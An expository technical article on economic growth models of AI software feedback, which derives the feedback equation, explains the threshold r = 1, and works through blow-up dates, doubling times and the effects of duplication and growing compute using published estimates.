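# Growth above, at and below the self-acceleration threshold in models of AI software feedback

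## The feedback equation and its solution

Models of AI software feedback describe how fast AI software improves once AI systems do the research that improves it. Most come from growth economics, which studies why output rises over decades, and treat a better algorithm much as economists treat any new idea. Researchers find it, it makes later work more productive, and the next one takes more effort to find. The models differ in detail but share one differential equation, and the kind of growth it produces depends on a number usually written r. Software improves at an accelerating pace when r is above one, a steady pace when r equals one, and a slowing pace when r is below one.

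In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count as software nearly everything in an AI system apart from the hardware: the architecture of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding" that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. An improvement in any of these gets more out of the same chips. AI companies also make progress by buying more and better chips, but the models leave this out. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, an improved AI system can go back into research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. The models therefore focus on the case in which AI does all the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson call accelerating progress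 under those conditions a "software intelligence explosion".

Full automation is an idealisation that keeps the mathematics short, and no company has reached it yet. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level.

Eth and Davidson explain the mechanism with a toy model that needs no calculus. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and every paper is an equal step forward. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18). The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows because the number of papers needed grows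 faster than the workforce. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up because the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed. The border between the two cases is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

### The quantities

Software efficiency, A, is the amount of AI research work that a fixed amount of computing hardware can do with the current software. If A doubles, chips that ran a thousand AI researchers can run two thousand of the same quality. The units of A are arbitrary, so A can start at 1, which makes every later value a multiple of the starting efficiency.

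This definition of progress is narrow. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes AI smarter. Eth and Davidson use a wider definition, in which a gain in capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. The mathematics is the same under both definitions as long as A stays proportional to the research work that each chip delivers.

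Research effort, E, is the total research labour going into improving software at a given moment. That labour is largely human today, but under full automation it comes entirely from A and the chips.

The growth rate, g, is the proportional increase of A per unit of time, or (1/A) dA/dt. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g, so a growth rate of 1.39 per year corresponds to a doubling time of six months. When g is changing, this is the time a doubling would take at the current growth rate, and the next doubling will take less time if g is rising or more if it is falling.

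### The law of motion

The equation that ties these quantities together is

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

or, after dividing both sides by A,

g = δ E^λ A^(−β).

The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to fix a problem in earlier growth models. In the best known of these, Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort, which amounts to setting λ = 1 and β = 0 above. More researchers should then mean permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a version in which the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research, and the two exponents determine how the growth rate responds to research effort and the level of technology.

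The duplication exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more simultaneous effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some of them repeat one another's work or wait on one another, an effect economists call stepping on toes.

The difficulty exponent β measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as A rises, an effect called fishing out. If A doubles while effort stays constant, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. At β = 1 the growth rate halves, so A rises by the same absolute amount each year. With a constant human workforce, any positive β makes the growth rate fall toward zero. Jones attributes about two centuries of sustained technical progress to growth in the number of people looking for ideas.

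The feedback parameter combines the two exponents:

r = λ / β.

A rearrangement of the law shows what r measures. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates it over time and obtains

A^β = A0^β + β δ ∫ E^λ dt,

where A0 is the starting value. The integral on the right is the research done so far, net of duplication. When λ = 1 it is simply cumulative research effort, and once that total is large compared with the starting point, A grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, which is to say to the power r. Each doubling of all the research ever done then yields r doublings of software. In the toy model the cost of a doubling rises by a factor of 2^β each time, so the fizzling case has β = 1.58 and r = 0.63, while the accelerating one has β = 0.58 and r = 1.71.

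Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, also characterise r, for any λ, as the ratio of the growth rate of efficiency to that of effort when both grow exponentially. If r is 1.5 and effort grows by 10% a year, software efficiency eventually grows by 15% a year. Outside that steady state, and with duplication, "doublings per doubling" is only an approximate description of r. For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give r = 2, but under full automation, where effort itself accelerates, each doubling of cumulative effort yields only about 1.33 doublings of software because adding researchers so quickly increases duplication.

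Economists have fitted versions of the law to computing hardware, crops and medicine. Eth and Davidson reach the same relation without starting from Jones. They assume that each doubling of cumulative research yields a fixed number of software doublings, and they support this with the experience curves of industry, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades, but these curves track production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson admit that most of their reasoning on this point is speculative or indirect. Erdil and colleagues tested whether research input matters in the law. For the chess engine Stockfish, where the data are unusually good, they found that it does (p = 0.004), though they could not rule out that something else drove both effort and progress. For the productivity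 of the whole US economy, they could not reject the hypothesis that measured research input has no influence. This is weak support for an equation that people use to extrapolate over many doublings, and the argument for it rests largely on its simplicity and the lack of a rival that fits better.

### Closing the loop

Up to this point E could be anything. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the 2024 post in which the research organisation presented the work of Erdil and colleagues, supplies the step that turns a law about research into a feedback loop. If AI does all the research, effort equals the efficiency of the software times the stock of compute (computing hardware) that runs it:

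E = cA

with c constant. Putting this into the law gives

dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A, and writing k for the constant δ c^λ, leaves

g = k A^s, with s = λ − β = β(r − 1).

In this feedback equation, s is the acceleration exponent, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^s. Without feedback, s would be −β because ideas get harder to find. Feeding AI's output back into research adds λ. Because β is positive, s has the same sign as r − 1, so the growth rate rises with A when r is above the threshold of 1 and falls when r is below it. Tadepalli obtains the same expression, β(r − 1), in a richer model in which AI never performs quite all research tasks. In that model, the expression holds only in the limit, and r is replaced by the smaller of two separate returns, one for efficiency and one for the range of tasks AI can do.

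Compute appears only inside k. A company with twice the chips has a growth rate 2^λ times higher at every level of software, but the sign of s is the same. A steadily growing stock of compute has a different effect because it keeps raising effort from outside the loop.

E = cA makes two simplifications that err in opposite directions. As Epoch AI notes, holding compute constant understates growth, because companies would keep buying chips. Treating research as pure thought overstates it, because AI researchers also run experiments, which take compute that better software may not save. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds experiments to the model by letting research output depend on both labour and compute. If compute accounts for a fixed share γ of the contribution, λ falls to (1 − γ)λ. With γ at one half, a feedback parameter of 1.2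 becomes 0.6, well below the threshold. If labour and compute substitute for each other less easily than the fixed-share case allows, explosive growth requires that ideas get easier to find as software improves, a condition under which even a constant human workforce would produce it. With respect to experiments, the plain equation is therefore the version most favourable to acceleration, and using it assumes that AI researchers can find ways to learn more from the same amount of experimental compute.

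### Solving the equation

The equation g = k A^s has an exact solution, and the shortest way to it goes through the growth rate rather than through A. Differentiate g with respect to time:

dg/dt = s k A^(s−1) dA/dt.

Since dA/dt is gA, and k A^s is g, the right-hand side reduces to s g²:

dg/dt = s g².

So the growth rate changes at a pace proportional to its own square. Now look at its reciprocal, 1/g. By the chain rule the derivative of 1/g is −(1/g²) dg/dt, and the squares cancel:

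d(1/g)/dt = −s.

The reciprocal of the growth rate changes at a constant speed. Starting from an initial growth rate g0, it follows a straight line:

1/g(t) = 1/g0 − s t.

Multiplying the line through by ln 2 gives the current doubling time, which shrinks or lengthens by a constant 0.69 times s years per year. This form is the most convenient for rough estimates because it requires only today's doubling time and s.

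To recover A, turn the line over to get the growth rate,

g(t) = g0 / (1 − s g0 t),

and use the fact that g is the time derivative of ln A. Integrating from 0 to t gives

ln A(t) = ln A0 − (1/s) ln(1 − s g0 t),

and hence

A(t) = A0 (1 − s g0 t)^(−1/s).

The division by s fails when s is zero. The growth rate then stays at g0, and the solution is the ordinary exponential, A(t) = A0 e^(g0 t). As s approaches zero from either side, the general solution approaches this exponential, just as compound interest approaches continuous compounding when the intervals get shorter. A system slightly above the threshold and one slightly below it therefore follow nearly the same path for a while.

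With compute fixed, the slope of the straight line distinguishes the three regimes. If r is above one, s is positive and the line slopes downward, so the doubling time reaches zero after a finite time, 1/(s g0), when the formula for A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. If r equals one, the line is flat, the doubling time stays constant, and growth is exponential. If r is below one, the line slopes upward and the doubling time increases without limit. At late times, A then grows approximately as time to the power 1/|s|.

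Slowing growth in this last sense is compatible with larger and larger gains, because a falling proportion of a rising quantity can still be a rising amount. The yearly addition to A shrinks only if s is below −1, which with λ = 1 means r below one half. When r is between one half and one, software gains more each year than the year before, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. A does not level off in any of the three regimes, because the equation contains no effective limit, meaning a highest software efficiency that anyone could reach on the given hardware. Any plateau has to come from outside the equation.

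### A worked example

This example assumes that λ = 1 (researchers never duplicate one another's work), that compute is fixed, and that software initially doubles every six months. The six-month figure comes from Eth and Davidson, who took the midpoint between an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months and an estimate that the cost of running them halved about every four. It describes the recent past, when people did most of the research.

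An initial doubling time of six months corresponds to an initial growth rate g0 of 0.693/0.5, or 1.386 per year. With λ = 1 the difficulty exponent is 1/r, so s = 1 − 1/r. For r = 1.2, s is one sixth and s g0 is 0.231 per year. After two years the bracket in the solution is 1 − 0.462 = 0.538, and 0.538 to the power −6 is about 41, so software is about 41 times as efficient as at the start. For r = 0.8, s is −0.25 and the solution is (1 + 0.347t)^4, which is 8.2 at two years. The table gives A as a multiple of its starting value.

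| Feedback parameter r | s | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 41 | 1,200 | 5.3 million |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 17 | 32 |

The doubling times behind these numbers change by a constant amount each year. At r = 1.2, the doubling time falls by about 1.4 months a year, from 6 months to 4.6, 3.2, 1.8 and finally 0.5. At r = 0.8, it lengthens by about 2.1 months a year and reaches 14.3 months after four years. A's growth rate therefore falls at r = 0.8, but its yearly gains still increase, from 2.3 in the first year to about 15 in the fourth.

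After one year, the most and least favourable rows differ by a factor of only about 1.5, which the error in any real measurement of software progress could easily hide. After four years, they differ by a factor of more than 160,000. The last entry in the top row is unreliable as a forecast because the curve reaches infinity only four months later, so small changes in r or g0 change the entry enormously. The entry also depends on r staying at 1.2 through more than twenty doublings.

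An initial doubling time of six months may be slow for a fully automated laboratory. Eth and Davidson guess that the added workforce could shorten it to a month or two. This would change only the dates, because time enters the solution only through the product g0 t. With an initial doubling time of one month, everything happens six times faster, and the table's columns stand for 2, 4, 6 and 8 months.

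An example from Eth and Davidson provides a check on the formula. They start from a doubling that takes one month, set r at 0.7, and find that each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last (41, 55, 74 and 100 days). In the solution, each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before, and with λ = 1 and r = 0.7 this factor is 2^0.43, or 1.35. The five doublings together produce a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year, so a process that fizzles by this definition can still move quickly while it lasts.

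Duplication, which lowers λ, brings growth closer to a plain exponential whether r is above or below 1. The acceleration exponent is s = λ(1 − 1/r), so halving λ at a given r halves s. With r = 1.2 and an initial doubling time of six months, software reaches about 1,700 times its initial efficiency after four years if λ = 0.5, against 5.3 million times without duplication. At r = 0.8, the same change in λ raises the four-year figure from 32 to 68. The feedback parameter r alone determines the kind of growth, but the speed at which a system departs from the exponential also depends on λ, so two analysts who agree on r can still disagree about the dates by years.

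### Two quantities called r

The letter r has two meanings in this field. Epoch AI, Eth and Davidson, and Erdil and colleagues use it for λ/β, the ratio defined above. Erdil and colleagues note that economists call this ratio the "returns to research effort". Ord uses r for the exponent in the general equation dA/dt = k A^r. When he substitutes E = cA into Jones's law, he gets r = 1 + λ − β, which is 1 + s in the notation used here.

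Both numbers equal one at the threshold, where λ equals β, so either is enough to tell which side of it a model falls on. They differ everywhere else, as this table for λ = 1 shows.

| λ/β | β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | linear |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.75 | fourth power of time |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | hyperbolic |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | hyperbolic |
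| 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | hyperbolic |

The ratio grows without limit as β approaches zero, while Ord's exponent stays below 2 as long as λ is at most one and ideas get harder to find. The exponent can also be negative when the ratio is positive. For example, the ratio of 0.32 that Epoch AI quotes for the US economy as a whole corresponds to an exponent of about −1.1 if λ = 1.

Converting the ratio r into Ord's exponent, 1 + λ(1 − 1/r), requires a value for λ. Mistaking the ratio for the exponent can produce sizeable errors. In the worked example, where λ = 1, a ratio of 1.2 takes the formula to infinity after about 4.3 years, but reading 1.2 as Ord's exponent gives 3.6 years. If researchers duplicate a good deal of work, so that λ = 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after 8.7 years, and the same misreading brings that forward by about five years.

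Whitfill and Wu use φ for what is here 1 − β. In the case without compute bottlenecks, their condition is that φ + λ exceeds one, and they note in a footnote that Erdil and colleagues express the same condition as a fraction. The sum φ + λ is Ord's exponent in different notation, so the test is the same. From here on, r always means the ratio λ/β.

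## Above one: hyperbolic growth and the blow-up date

When the feedback parameter r is above one, the formula for software efficiency becomes infinite after a time 1/(s g0), at the blow-up date t*. In this hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Exponential growth also has no upper limit, but it stays finite at every date because each doubling takes as long as the last.

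### Adding up the doublings

In the accelerating case of Eth and Davidson's toy model, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed | Time taken | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 4th | 8 | 6.75 | 0.84 months | 5.5 months |
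| 10th | 512 | 77 | 4.6 days | 7.5 months |
| 20th | 524,288 | 4,434 | 6 hours | 7.97 months |

The total time taken by the doublings approaches 8 months but never exceeds it. The first doubling takes a quarter of the 8 months, which leaves 6, and each later doubling takes a quarter of the time that remains. Eth and Davidson therefore put the vertical asymptote of this scenario 8 months after AI takes over the research.

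The lower rows of the table also depend on AI researchers dividing their work perfectly. Each researcher needs a month to write a paper, yet in the 20th doubling half a million of them finish more than four thousand papers in six hours. This is possible only if over a hundred researchers can share one paper and finish it over a hundred times faster. The toy model assumes no duplication (λ = 1), and near the blow-up date this has to hold however many researchers there are and however little time they have.

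In the general case each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. If the first one takes a time D, and q stands for 2^(−s), the total is

D (1 + q + q² + q³ + …) = D / (1 − q).

The sum is finite whenever q is below one, which is to say whenever s is positive and r is above one. To find D, set A equal to 2A0 in the exact solution. That gives 1 − s g0 D = 2^(−s), or

D = (1 − 2^(−s)) / (s g0).

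The numerator is 1 − q, which cancels, and so

t* = 1 / (s g0).

The blow-up date follows because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If successive doublings instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the doubling times would still shrink toward zero, but their total would grow without limit and there would be no blow-up date.

In the worked example, with r = 1.2, λ = 1 and an initial doubling time of six months, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. The first takes 5.7 months rather than six because the growth rate rises during it. All the doublings together take 5.7 / 0.109 = 52 months, so the blow-up date is 4.3 years after the start.

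That small gap between the doubling time at the initial growth rate and the actual length of the first doubling noticeably affects published dates. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so s = 0.39. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software progress has recently taken to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. They stop the sum there, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, continue it to infinity and get a blow-up date of 19.0 months. If the 4.5 months instead describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months and the blow-up comes at 16.7 months.

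The value of λ matters more than this. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas Jones expected duplicated work to make the gain less than double. With λ = 1 and the same r of about 1.39, the same first doubling time leads to a blow-up after nearly 26 months.

### How the date depends on r and on the starting pace

The next table applies the formula with λ = 1 and compute fixed. The one-month doubling time column matches the faster end of Eth and Davidson's guess for a newly automated field. The last column gives A, as a multiple of its starting value, halfway to the blow-up date.

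| r | s | Length of each doubling relative to the last | t* from a six-month doubling time | t* from a one-month doubling time | A at half of t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 89% | 4.3 years | 8.7 months | 64 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 79% | 2.2 years | 4.3 months | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% | 1.4 years | 2.9 months | 4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 63% | 1.1 years | 2.2 months | 2.8 |

The starting pace only rescales the blow-up date t*, while raising r brings it forward most when r is close to one. Raising r from 1.2 to 1.5 halves the time to blow-up, but raising it from 2 to 3 shortens that time by only a quarter. As r falls toward one, t* grows without limit.

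The blow-up date t* also has a lower bound. With λ = 1, s stays below one as long as ideas get any harder to find, so t* cannot come sooner than 1/g0, which is 8.7 months for an initial doubling time of six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 model of this limiting case by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the new machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total time converges to four years. Each doubling takes exactly half as long as the one before because Solomonoff left out both diminishing returns and duplication.

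The path to t* looks much the same for every r if one watches only the growth rate. Since s g0 is 1/t*, the solution for the growth rate becomes

g(t) = g0 / (1 − t/t*).

The growth rate doubles by half of t*, whatever the values of r, λ and g0. It reaches ten times the starting rate at 90% of t* and a hundred times at 99%. Chan and colleagues' 17 months for a tenfold speed-up is thus about 90% of the 19 months Li and colleagues give for growth to become infinite. A laboratory that starts with a six-month doubling time has only reached a three-month doubling time at half of t*.

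How far software has improved by then does depend on r. In the same terms, the solution for efficiency is

A(t) = A0 (1 − t/t*)^(−1/s),

so each time the remaining time halves, A goes through another 1/s doublings. That is six doublings for r = 1.2, three for r = 1.5 and two for r = 2. With r = 1.2, software is 64 times as efficient after 2.2 years, about 4,100 times after 3.2 years and about 260,000 times after 3.8. Every improvement beyond that falls in the last six and a half months. On an ordinary graph with a linear scale, the curve looks flat for most of the four years and then turns almost vertical.

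The formula also works from any later starting point, because the equation does not depend explicitly on time. If the current growth rate is g, the time left is 1/(s g), or 1.44/s times the current doubling time. At r = 1.2 the time left is always 8.7 current doubling times, and at r = 2 it is 2.9. An observer who knew s could therefore date the blow-up from the current growth rate alone, without knowing when the feedback began.

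Li and colleagues examine how exact such a date could be if improvements came at random moments instead of continuously. In their model each improvement multiplies A by some factor, and the average rate at which improvements arrive rises with A as the feedback equation requires. A still reaches infinity in finite time with certainty if r is above one, and never does otherwise, but the date is now random. With s = 0.39 and improvements that each double the software, the expected time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 2.1 and 7.1 times. If that doubling time is 4.5 months, the expected time left is 19 months, with a range of about 10 to 32 months.

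The range narrows in months as the blow-up approaches, but a forecast made late in the process has the same error, as a percentage of the time left, as one made at the beginning. These figures assume that the forecaster knows s exactly. The spread comes from the size of the improvements, and it shrinks toward the single date given by the smooth equation if progress consists of many small steps. Li and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts, and nobody has established what step size is realistic.

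### Growing compute

The dates so far assume a fixed stock of chips. Suppose instead that compute grows at a constant rate n, so that it equals its starting value times e^(nt). Ord's version of the law of motion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* keeps compute as a separate factor, raised to the power λ, before he holds it constant. Leaving the factor in gives

g = k e^(λnt) A^s.

Since g is (1/A) dA/dt, one can collect the terms in A on one side and the terms in t on the other, and integrate both from the start:

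(A0^(−s) − A^(−s)) / s = k (e^(λnt) − 1) / (λn).

As A goes to infinity, A^(−s) goes to zero. The initial growth rate g0 is k A0^s, so dividing by k A0^(−s) × g0 / k, that is by k itself, turns the left side into 1/(s g0):

1 / (s g0) = (e^(λn t*) − 1) / (λn),

and solving for t* gives

t* = ln(1 + λn / (s g0)) / (λn).

The left side of the equation before last is the old blow-up date. The right side is the research time up to the new date, measured in years at the starting level of compute. With λ = 1 and compute doubling every year (n = 0.693), two calendar years equal 3/0.693, or 4.3, years at the starting level. The blow-up date for r = 1.2 therefore moves from 4.3 years to 2.0.

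When r is larger, the extra chips have less time to accumulate, so they bring the blow-up date forward by less. The date moves from 2.2 years to 1.3 years for r = 1.5, and from 1.4 years to 1.0 years for r = 2. As n goes to zero, the formula reduces to 1/(s g0).

Yearly doubling is a moderate assumption by recent standards. Eth and Davidson cite a rise of about four times a year since 2010 in training compute for the most powerful AI systems, and at that rate the blow-up for r = 1.2 would come after 1.4 years. But that figure covers the largest training runs, not all the chips available for research, and part of the rise came from higher spending, which cannot quadruple every year for long. The formula also relies on the simplification E = cA, which leaves out the compute that experiments need.

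### What an infinite value means

A finite set of chips cannot do an infinite amount of research work. Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes A will reach infinity, and that they typically expect the model to stop matching reality before t*. Chan and colleagues argue that the model must fail by then, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Eth and Davidson add that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms, one of which must be the best.

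Ord compares this with physics, where a singularity in a model often marks where the model must break down and some effect not yet included must take over. Under this reading, the equation must fail by t* but can still be useful before then. He argues that a model may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability, because a hyperbola climbs so far just before t*. The model is useful if it predicts that range better than an equally simple alternative, such as an exponential.

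How close to t* the model fails depends on r. If growth stops once software is M times as efficient as at the start, it stops at t* (1 − M^(−s)). At r = 2, software becomes a thousand times as efficient only about 17 days before the blow-up date of 1.4 years. At r = 1.2, it reaches that point after 3.0 years, 16 months before the blow-up date. So when r is large, the blow-up date is a fair guide to when any high limit would take effect, but when r is only slightly above one, a modest limit could end the acceleration long before that date.

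World population followed a hyperbola for a long time and then stopped. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day is now weeks away, and the population's growth rate has been falling since the 1960s. The fit did describe past growth, and the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over most of the last million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its own size, which is the feedback equation with s = 1. The extrapolation failed despite the long fit because the pattern changed within a decade of the calculation.

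The infinity marks a failure of the model, so it is a poor way to define an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The two coincide in the feedback equation because a constant s above zero leads to infinity. Outside the equation, s can fall, so acceleration can end before capabilities reach infinity, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that acceleration at one moment does not imply acceleration forever. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the compression of years of advances into months or less, which could happen without capabilities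 going to infinity.

Some measures of ability, however, can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system does tasks that take an hour each. If it fails one task in ten, it fails about every ten hours. If it fails one in a hundred, it fails about every hundred hours, and if it never fails, the time between failures is infinite. Meanwhile, the share of tasks it does correctly rises from 90% to 99% to 100%. The mean time between failures therefore becomes infinite at t* when the share of tasks done correctly reaches 100%.

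Physicists call an infinity of this sort a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. An essential singularity remains under every choice. Ord gives the example of black holes. Their first mathematical description, in 1916, contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity disappears in other coordinates, while the one at the centre does not.

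The logarithm of A also becomes infinite at t*, though more slowly, so measuring progress in doublings gives the same blow-up date as measuring it in multiples. The infinity disappears only on a scale with a finite maximum, such as percentage correct.

Ord places the "time horizon", a widely used measure of AI ability, close to the harmless kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes this measure, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in METR's test, for tasks of any length, but it could still lack other abilities, such as learning continually or from few examples. Ord also doubts that such a measure could drive the feedback, because it records how long a system can work without error and not how fast it works.

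Software efficiency, A, cannot become infinite, because that would mean unlimited research work from chips that perform a limited number of operations each second. Even if it could, Ord notes, a system with unlimited effective compute might not be good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on problems without such a check.

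## Just above one: how slowly the acceleration starts

A feedback parameter r of 1.01 gives hyperbolic growth, as an r of 2 does, but the acceleration starts much more slowly. In the worked example, where software initially doubles every six months, an r of 1.01 puts the blow-up date 73 years away, and growth stays close to a plain exponential for the first ten years.

### The 1/s rule

The growth rate is g = k A^s, so it doubles when A^s doubles, and that happens when A has grown by a factor of 2^(1/s). Software must therefore double 1/s times before its growth rate doubles once. With λ = 1 the acceleration exponent s is 1 − 1/r, and

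1/s = r / (r − 1),

which grows without limit as r falls toward one. The table applies the rule to the worked example.

| r | Doublings of A before g doubles once | Gain in A by then | When g has doubled | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 64 | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2,048 | 4.0 years | 7.9 years |
| 1.05 | 21 | 2.1 million | 7.6 years | 15 years |
| 1.01 | 101 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 36 years | 73 years |

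Smaller changes in the growth rate take proportionally fewer doublings. The growth rate rises 10% above its starting value after 0.14/s doublings, which is less than one at r = 1.2, about three at r = 1.05 and about fourteen at r = 1.01. At r = 1.01, the doubling time shortens from 6 months to 5.5 over six and a half years.

Duplicated research slows the start further. With λ = 0.5, the growth rate doubles only after 12 doublings at r = 1.2 and 42 at r = 1.05.

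A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires A to grow by a factor of 10^(1/s), which is a million at r = 1.2 and 10^21 at r = 1.05. Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold speed-up using s = 0.39, which requires A to grow less than 400-fold. Their result holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerges. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research and call the uncertainty substantial. If the true value were 1.05, with λ = 1, the same tenfold rise would take more than thirteen years in the worked example.

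### Time to a million-fold gain

The blow-up date changes abruptly at the threshold, because it is finite for every r above one and does not exist at one or below. The time software needs to become a million times as efficient has no such break. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord obtains the time to reach any level by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the current speed dA/dt. Over a finite range of A, a slightly different r gives a slightly different speed at every point and so a slightly different total. For a gain of M times, the feedback equation gives

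T = (1 − M^(−s)) / (s g0),

and in the exponential case T = ln M / g0.

| r | Time to a thousand-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain | Doubling time at that point | Time to a million-fold gain if compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 years | 88 years | 16 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.95 | 6.0 years | 14.7 years | 12 months | 3.5 years |
| 0.99 | 5.2 years | 10.7 years | 6.9 months | 3.1 years |
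| 1 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 6 months | 3.0 years |
| 1.01 | 4.8 years | 9.3 years | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.05 | 4.2 years | 7.3 years | 3.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 18 days | 1.9 years |

Moving r from 0.99 to 1.01 takes the process across the threshold and saves about 1.4 years out of ten. Moving it from 1.05 to 1.2, entirely on the accelerating side, saves more than twice as much. For small s the time is approximately

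T ≈ (ln M / g0) (1 − ½ s ln M).

The correction to exponential growth depends on the product of s and ln M, so growth looks exponential as long as that product is close to zero. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so an s of 0.01 shortens the time to a million-fold gain by about 7%, and an s of −0.01 lengthens it by about as much. However close to zero s is, its sign makes a large difference only when M is large enough that s ln M is no longer close to zero.

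The last column shows how much these long waits depend on a fixed stock of chips. When compute doubles every year, research effort rises even if software doesn't improve, and a process at r = 0.95 reaches a million-fold gain in 3.5 years instead of 14.7. Blow-up comes after 3.5 years instead of 15 at r = 1.05, and after 5.7 years instead of 73 at r = 1.01. Growth in this column speeds up on both sides of the threshold, and most of the early speed-up comes from the chips. Accelerating software progress at a company that is buying hardware therefore doesn't show that r is above one.

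### Running out of room first

A process with r barely above one may reach the effective limit of its hardware before its growth looks unusual. Nobody knows where that limit lies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts it 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the point of full automation, a range that rests partly on guesswork. If the limit is six factors of ten away, or about 20 doublings, the growth rate when software reaches it would be 1.9 times its starting value at r = 1.05 and 1.15 times at r = 1.01. If the limit is sixteen factors of ten away, the growth rate would be 5.8 and 1.4 times its starting value. These numbers assume that r stays constant until software reaches the limit. If r fell before then, the acceleration would be weaker.

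Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ most when r is just above one. Tadepalli's definition requires the ratio of the proportional rise in the growth rate to the proportional rise in A to stay above zero as A goes to infinity, which rules out a temporary rise in the growth rate. In the feedback equation this ratio is s, so an s of 0.01 meets the definition just as an s of 0.5 does. But an s of 0.01 would fall short of the compression of years into months that Chan and colleagues have in mind. Even software with r = 1.05 and six factors of ten of room to improve would accelerate all the way to its limit and finish at less than twice its starting pace.

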